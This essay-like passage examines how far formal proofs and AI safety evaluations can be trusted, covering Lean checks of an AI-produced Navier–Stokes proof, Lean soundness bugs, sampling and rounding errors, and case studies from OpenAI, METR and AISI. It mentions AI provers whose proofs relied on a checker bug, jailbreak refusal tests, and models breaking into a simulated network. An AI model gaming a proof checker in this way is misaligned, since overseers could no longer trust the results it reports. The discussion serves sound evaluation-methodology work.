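On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and that formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

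The formal statement is narrower than many people's idea of the Navier–Stokes problem. The official prize problem lists four alternatives, and OpenAI's repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains Lean proofs of the two that allow an outside force, (C) and (D). Whether a fluid can break down without such a force is a different question. A reader can learn this only by comparing the Lean statement with the official problem, a comparison that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes as part of the mathematical review.

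Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise another objection in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They argue that the Lean proof doesn't follow the written one, so it can't show that the written lemmas and arguments are correct. They accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

A lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The paper also bounds a quantity involving pressure in terms of the size of a velocity difference. The Lean version uses a different argument, and its bound also depends on how fast the velocity difference changes from place to place. These weaker lemmas are still strong enough to prove the final theorem.

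Translating a proof into Lean can also repair it, as a smaller example shows. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a false proof. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that the translation compiled might conclude that the original proof was correct.

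Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, because a translator has to resolve ambiguities. Their claim is about translating every possible text, so people can still check a particular translation, as the three researchers did for these two lemmas.

Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. That is compatible with the criticism, which is about the written argument rather than the theorem. The difference matters to anyone who uses a paper's intermediate results. Safety evaluators often take a margin or sample size from a lemma, but the check covers only the constants that appear in Lean. KAPPA avoids this problem by checking each result separately.

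### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Even when a formal theorem matches the paper's claim, its proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. In the summer of 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs in the kernel that made it possible to prove false statements.

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the fix, released on 22 July. To exploit the bug, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in simpler ways. The bug didn't affect comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

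The other bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, according to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

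The kernel had not fully checked certain definitions of nested data types. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that a malicious program could use this to prove anything, even when the user ran comparator. Nanoda, an independently written checker, didn't have this bug, but Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Kumar's proof passed both checkers by also exploiting an unrelated bug in Nanoda. Using two checkers still makes cheating harder, because a false proof has to pass both.

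*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that anyone who read Kumar's proof, including Claude, could see that it was cheating. Its author is betting that within a year a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers.

A fault outside the kernel can also make a false proof look valid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a few lines as successful even though they prove nothing. The fault was in a function that extracts pieces of text, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

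These bugs are unlikely to affect a person who formalizes a bound in good faith, since exploiting them takes deliberate or very unusual code. AI provers are a greater concern because their training rewards them for any proof the checker accepts. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an earlier bug that let a command report success without a complete proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it.

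### From the theorem to the running code

A formal bound is about mathematical objects, but evaluators draw prompts and calculate results with ordinary software. A mistake in that software can make a reported bound wrong even if the theorem is right.

Computers usually draw "random" prompts with a pseudorandom generator, which computes a fixed sequence from a starting number called the seed. Suppose an evaluator splits a test across ten machines, which each draw 100 prompts using the same seed. All ten draw the same 100 prompts. If none of the 1,000 results is a failure, the script reports a ceiling of 0.30% on the failure rate, but 100 independent prompts can justify a ceiling no lower than 2.95%.

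Rounding can also produce a ceiling that is too low. After three billion clean trials, the term 0.05^(1/n) in the exact bound is about 0.999999999. 32-bit arithmetic has no number between about 0.99999994 and 1, so the computer rounds the term to 1 and the script returns a ceiling of exactly zero. The more common 64-bit arithmetic is precise enough here.

An evaluator can avoid rounding by having Lean check the answer with whole numbers. A ceiling of 0.30% is valid after 1,000 clean prompts if 0.997^1000 is less than 1/20, which is the same as

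20 × 997^1000 < 1000^1000

Both sides are whole numbers with about 3,000 digits, and Lean can compare them exactly. Lean's "native_decide" command can speed up such calculations by running compiled code, but the user then has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that compiler bugs have made it possible to prove contradictions this way.

The script that counts failures is harder to cover with a theorem. If it looks for the exact word "HARMFUL" in a judge's verdicts, and the judge writes "Harmful" instead, the script counts every harmful answer as a pass. The 0.30% is then a valid bound on how often the judge writes the word in capitals, but not on how often the answers are harmful.

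Bagnall and Stewart's MLCert (2019) was an early attempt to connect proofs about learning with working programs. They wrote learning procedures in Coq, proved bounds on their true error, and used Coq to turn them into executable code. They also proved bounds for neural networks trained on images of handwritten characters with TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning library. This approach closes much of the gap between the procedure in the theorem and the one that runs. A user still has to trust that the translation into executable code is correct and that the images are independent.

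*Vero* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write programs and their proofs together for whole software repositories. Its developers found that specifications, the formal descriptions of what a program should do, can have defects that human reviewers miss. Vero therefore lets an agent submit a machine-checked proof that the reference program violates its specification, that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications conflict even though a program could satisfy each one alone. The developers used such proofs to correct the benchmark. This method can't detect a specification that is consistent but requires the wrong thing, such as one for a script that counts the word "HARMFUL" in capitals.

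## Published AI evaluations checked against the conditions

Most published AI evaluations don't cite a theorem, and many give no measure of uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

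### How benchmark papers choose their questions

An error bar for a wider population also requires a sample from that population. In the same review, 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their questions, and 7.0% used it for all of them. At least 27.0% used some convenience sampling, taking whatever questions were already available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger ones.

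The review doesn't report how many benchmarks had both a random sample and an uncertainty estimate. The share can't exceed 16.0%, and it would be about 2.7% if the two practices were unrelated. The review also doesn't count the articles that state what their error bars assume, such as that the questions are independent. It covers only conference articles, so it gives no figures for system cards or government test reports.

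The percentages are approximate, mainly because reviewers had to interpret what each article did. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, repeats the 16% figure and warns against overinterpreting it. A missing error bar doesn't mean a reported difference is noise. If one model beats another by 30 points on 1,000 separate questions, the gap is clearly real even without a statistical test. But a reader can't check a closer comparison, or a claim that failures are rare, without knowing what the evaluator sampled and how.

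The four evaluations below range from one that reports an exact interval to a demonstration that needs no interval. In each evaluation, a condition may be met by design, stated but doubtful, unstated, or not needed. All four meet the measurability condition by design because they record pass/fail results with finitely many possible outcomes. None uses conformal prediction, so none needs exchangeability as a separate condition.

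### An exact interval for one prompt

Nazeri and colleagues compared their search method with 99% Clopper–Pearson confidence limits, which cover one fixed prompt at two settings of the model's randomness.

Most of the conditions hold by design here. Each reply is a new draw from the model's probabilities, so the replies are independent and equally likely to be harmful. Only a fault in the setup, such as a reused random seed, would change this. The replies are sampled directly from the target population, which is all replies to that prompt at that setting. The main doubt is whether the judge is accurate, because the formula treats every verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" as correct.

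Nazeri and colleagues also point out that the limits jump as replies accumulate. After 1,000 harmless replies, the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies at their confidence level is 1 − 0.005^(1/1000), or about 0.53%. If one of the 1,000 had been harmful, it would be about 0.74%. A reader who picks the lowest point on the curve is choosing the number of replies after seeing the data.

To make a claim about more than a single prompt, an evaluator can write a program that randomly picks one of 100 attack templates and one of 10 harmful requests for each trial. The results are then independent draws from everything the program can produce. But if the 100 templates are meant to represent attacks in general, they are themselves a sample, and the evaluator has at most 100 independent groups.

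### OpenAI's refusal rate for hacking requests

Developers usually present safety figures differently. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, a failure rate of 8.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model do something it has been trained to refuse. OpenAI does not give the number of requests or an uncertainty interval beside the two refusal rates.

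The exact 95% upper bound on Astra's failure rate depends on the missing number of requests. It would be about 12.5% with 200 independent requests and about 9.6% with 2,000. Both bounds would be too low if the requests came from a few dozen templates, because of the design effect.

The comparison between the models is much less sensitive to sample size. Even with 50 independent requests per model, a gap of 32.5 points would be about four standard errors. OpenAI claims only that Astra refuses "more robustly", and almost any reasonable number of requests would be enough to support that claim.

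The origin of the requests is a bigger problem. If OpenAI collected many of them because they had worked against earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol would do badly partly because of how the set was built, and Astra's lead would shrink on fresh jailbreaks. Astra may also have trained on similar attacks, since OpenAI had already used automated searches for jailbreaks to improve its safeguards. OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty by stating where the test requests came from and whether training used anything like them.

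The rate also describes only part of the deployed system. OpenAI has the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and it monitors those users' conversations. These measures may still catch a jailbreak that gets past the model's own training, so 8.5% isn't an estimate of how often hackers get what they want from Astra, and OpenAI doesn't present it as one.

### METR's 12-hour time horizon

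METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimated a horizon of just under 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which it added in February 2026. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and doesn't take the specific estimate literally.

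METR (2026) explains the calculation. The test suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with 1 to 20 similar tasks. A model typically attempts every task eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve in which

odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the human completion time, h is the horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the odds on a 3-hour task are 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance of success.

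METR computes the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws families at random, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to each resulting sample, and the spread of the horizons gives the interval.

METR's method draws whole task families, which accounts for dependence between repeated attempts at the same task. Many evaluations ignore this dependence. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Attempts at the same task therefore mostly agree, and METR's method avoids counting them as 1,800 or so independent results.

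It is less clear that the families are independent draws from any population. METR assembled the suite from a few collections of tasks, and tasks from one collection can favour the same skills. One collection, RE-Bench, has five tasks on optimizing machine-learning systems, and Opus 4.6 did especially well on it. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, the model's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, and the lower figure is still inside the interval.

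The suite isn't a random sample of software work either. METR picked self-contained tasks with clear success criteria that a program can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR acknowledges this and warns that models do worse on messier tasks and that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate every job. The interval is best read as applying to other tasks of the kind METR would have picked.

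#### The curve beyond the longest task

The upper end of the interval is 66 hours, but no task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours. The suite therefore can't directly test the model on 66-hour tasks, so the upper limit depends on the assumed curve. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

METR tested how sensitive the fit is by replacing the results on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on trivial tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it dropped to 50% success at a longer task length.

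*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

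The bootstrap also treats the human completion times as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. A rough correction for this noise lowers the horizons of the leading models by around 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty about human times widens the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Because one correction lowers the horizons and another raises them, a reader can't simply shift the 12-hour figure up or down. The doubling rate is less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

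METR partly meets the condition that choices be made before seeing the data. It chooses the software that runs each model on a small, separate set of tasks before the main test, which meets the condition. The analysis is harder to fix in advance. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Its reviewers can also change a run's score after checking whether the model cheated. METR discloses both the correction and the review practice.

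METR has since revised the suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new task, models design AI evaluations and METR's researchers judge whether the designs are useful. Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but human judging adds the condition that the judges are consistent and fair.

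### Twelve successful attacks on one network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with standard defences. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models can find and exploit a route through a network where nobody planted one.

In the task described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models started with network access but no login credentials for the company's systems. They had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research division's main administrator account. There is little to dispute in the scoring because a model either has the hash or doesn't.

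Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its runs.

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do this, so the claim doesn't require independent runs, a random sample of networks or a number of attempts fixed in advance. Earlier in 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in only three of ten attempts on an easier range, but that showed just as conclusively that the model could do it.

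Estimating how reliably a model succeeds requires the number of successes. For three successes out of ten, the exact 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%. For 12 successes in 12 independent runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs give a lower bound of about 76%, but counting the interrupted run as a failure would reduce it to about 66%. These bounds apply only to the network tested.

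An existence claim depends on an accurate description of the test, and AISI found a flaw in its own setup. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI says the models in effect started with the foothold of an attacker who had already got in. The result therefore shows that they can take over the research division from such a position, but not whether they could have got in from outside.

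*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) lists many other limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it says the results don't reflect performance in public deployment. No security team was watching the network. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later. None of these limits undermines AISI's claim, and readers applying the result to a real company can see how the test conditions differ.

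AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a larger budget might let the models do more. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more text to work with or different prompting. If Sol also had 12 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would be 22%, and this bound would apply only to the budget and prompts that AISI used.

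Press coverage of the result introduced selection. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) used the fastest of the 12 runs for its headline. The median run, according to Zorz, took 15.4 hours, almost three times as long.

### Where each evaluation stands

In the table, "unstated" in OpenAI's column means that the condition doesn't appear where OpenAI gives the rates.

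| | Nazeri and colleagues | OpenAI | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Limits on the chance of a harmful reply to one prompt | Astra refuses more jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours | Two models can break into this network |
| Sample | Growing numbers of replies to one prompt | Unstated | About 230 tasks in 80 families | 12 runs and 11 completed runs on one network |
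| What varies at random | The model's choice of words | Unstated | Families, tasks and attempts | Not needed |
| Independence | Met by design | Unstated | Stated but doubtful | Not needed |
| Bounded scores | Met by design | Met by design | Met by design | Not needed |
| Assumed curve | Not needed | Not needed | Stated but doubtful | Not needed |
| Inputs match the target population | Met by design | Unstated | Stated but doubtful | Not needed |
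| Choices fixed before the data | Met by design at any one sample size | Unstated | Met by design for the setup, doubtful for the analysis | Not needed |
| Correct scoring | Stated but doubtful | Unstated | Met by design | Met by design |

An evaluation with many doubtful entries isn't necessarily the worst. METR's has several because METR attempts a hard claim about a wide range of tasks and explains how it arrived at the number. OpenAI's has many unstated entries, but it makes only a modest comparison, and the difference it reports is large. Treating 91.5% as a guarantee about all jailbreaks, or 12 out of 12 as a success rate against real companies, is unjustified because neither source supplies the conditions needed for either conclusion.

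### What a report would have to disclose

*LatentMD* (2026), which measures formatting failures in text from language models, gives 95% intervals although the models run at temperature zero, where they always pick the most likely next word. According to its appendix, the intervals reflect the choice of prompts. The paper uses 15 tasks per language, drawn at random from a larger pool with five at each of three difficulty levels, and gives the random seed. This short disclosure is enough to show that the intervals apply to that pool of tasks and not to whatever users might ask. It also shows that the formula is slightly too cautious in one respect, since fixing the number of tasks at each difficulty level makes the results vary less than the formula assumes.

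To let readers check the conditions behind a failure rate, a report would need to give:

- The exact claim, and the population of inputs and circumstances it covers. The checklist by Bean and colleagues similarly asks benchmark authors to specify their scope and acknowledge what they exclude.
- How the evaluator obtained the inputs. If the draw was random, readers need to know what list it was from. If the inputs come from older tests or known jailbreaks, they need to know whether the model trained on anything similar.
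- The number of inputs, the groups they fall into, the number of attempts at each, and any attempts that didn't finish. One unfinished run moved GPT-6 Astra's lower bound by ten points.
- Which of these the interval treats as random, and the method that produced it.
- How many models, settings and prompts the evaluator tried, which of them were fixed in advance, and what ended the test.
- Who or what scored the results, and how often that scorer is wrong on examples that people have labelled.
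- How the tested system differs from the deployed one, including any safeguards that were off.
- The result for every input, labelled by group.

Developers can publish individual results while keeping the questions private, which addresses any concern they may have about leaking the test into future training data. METR withholds about 85% of its tasks and still publishes its raw data and analysis code. Outsiders can therefore test assumptions that METR's own intervals don't account for, such as the assumption that human completion times are exact. They still can't check whether METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have done so and has asked it for the data needed to find out.
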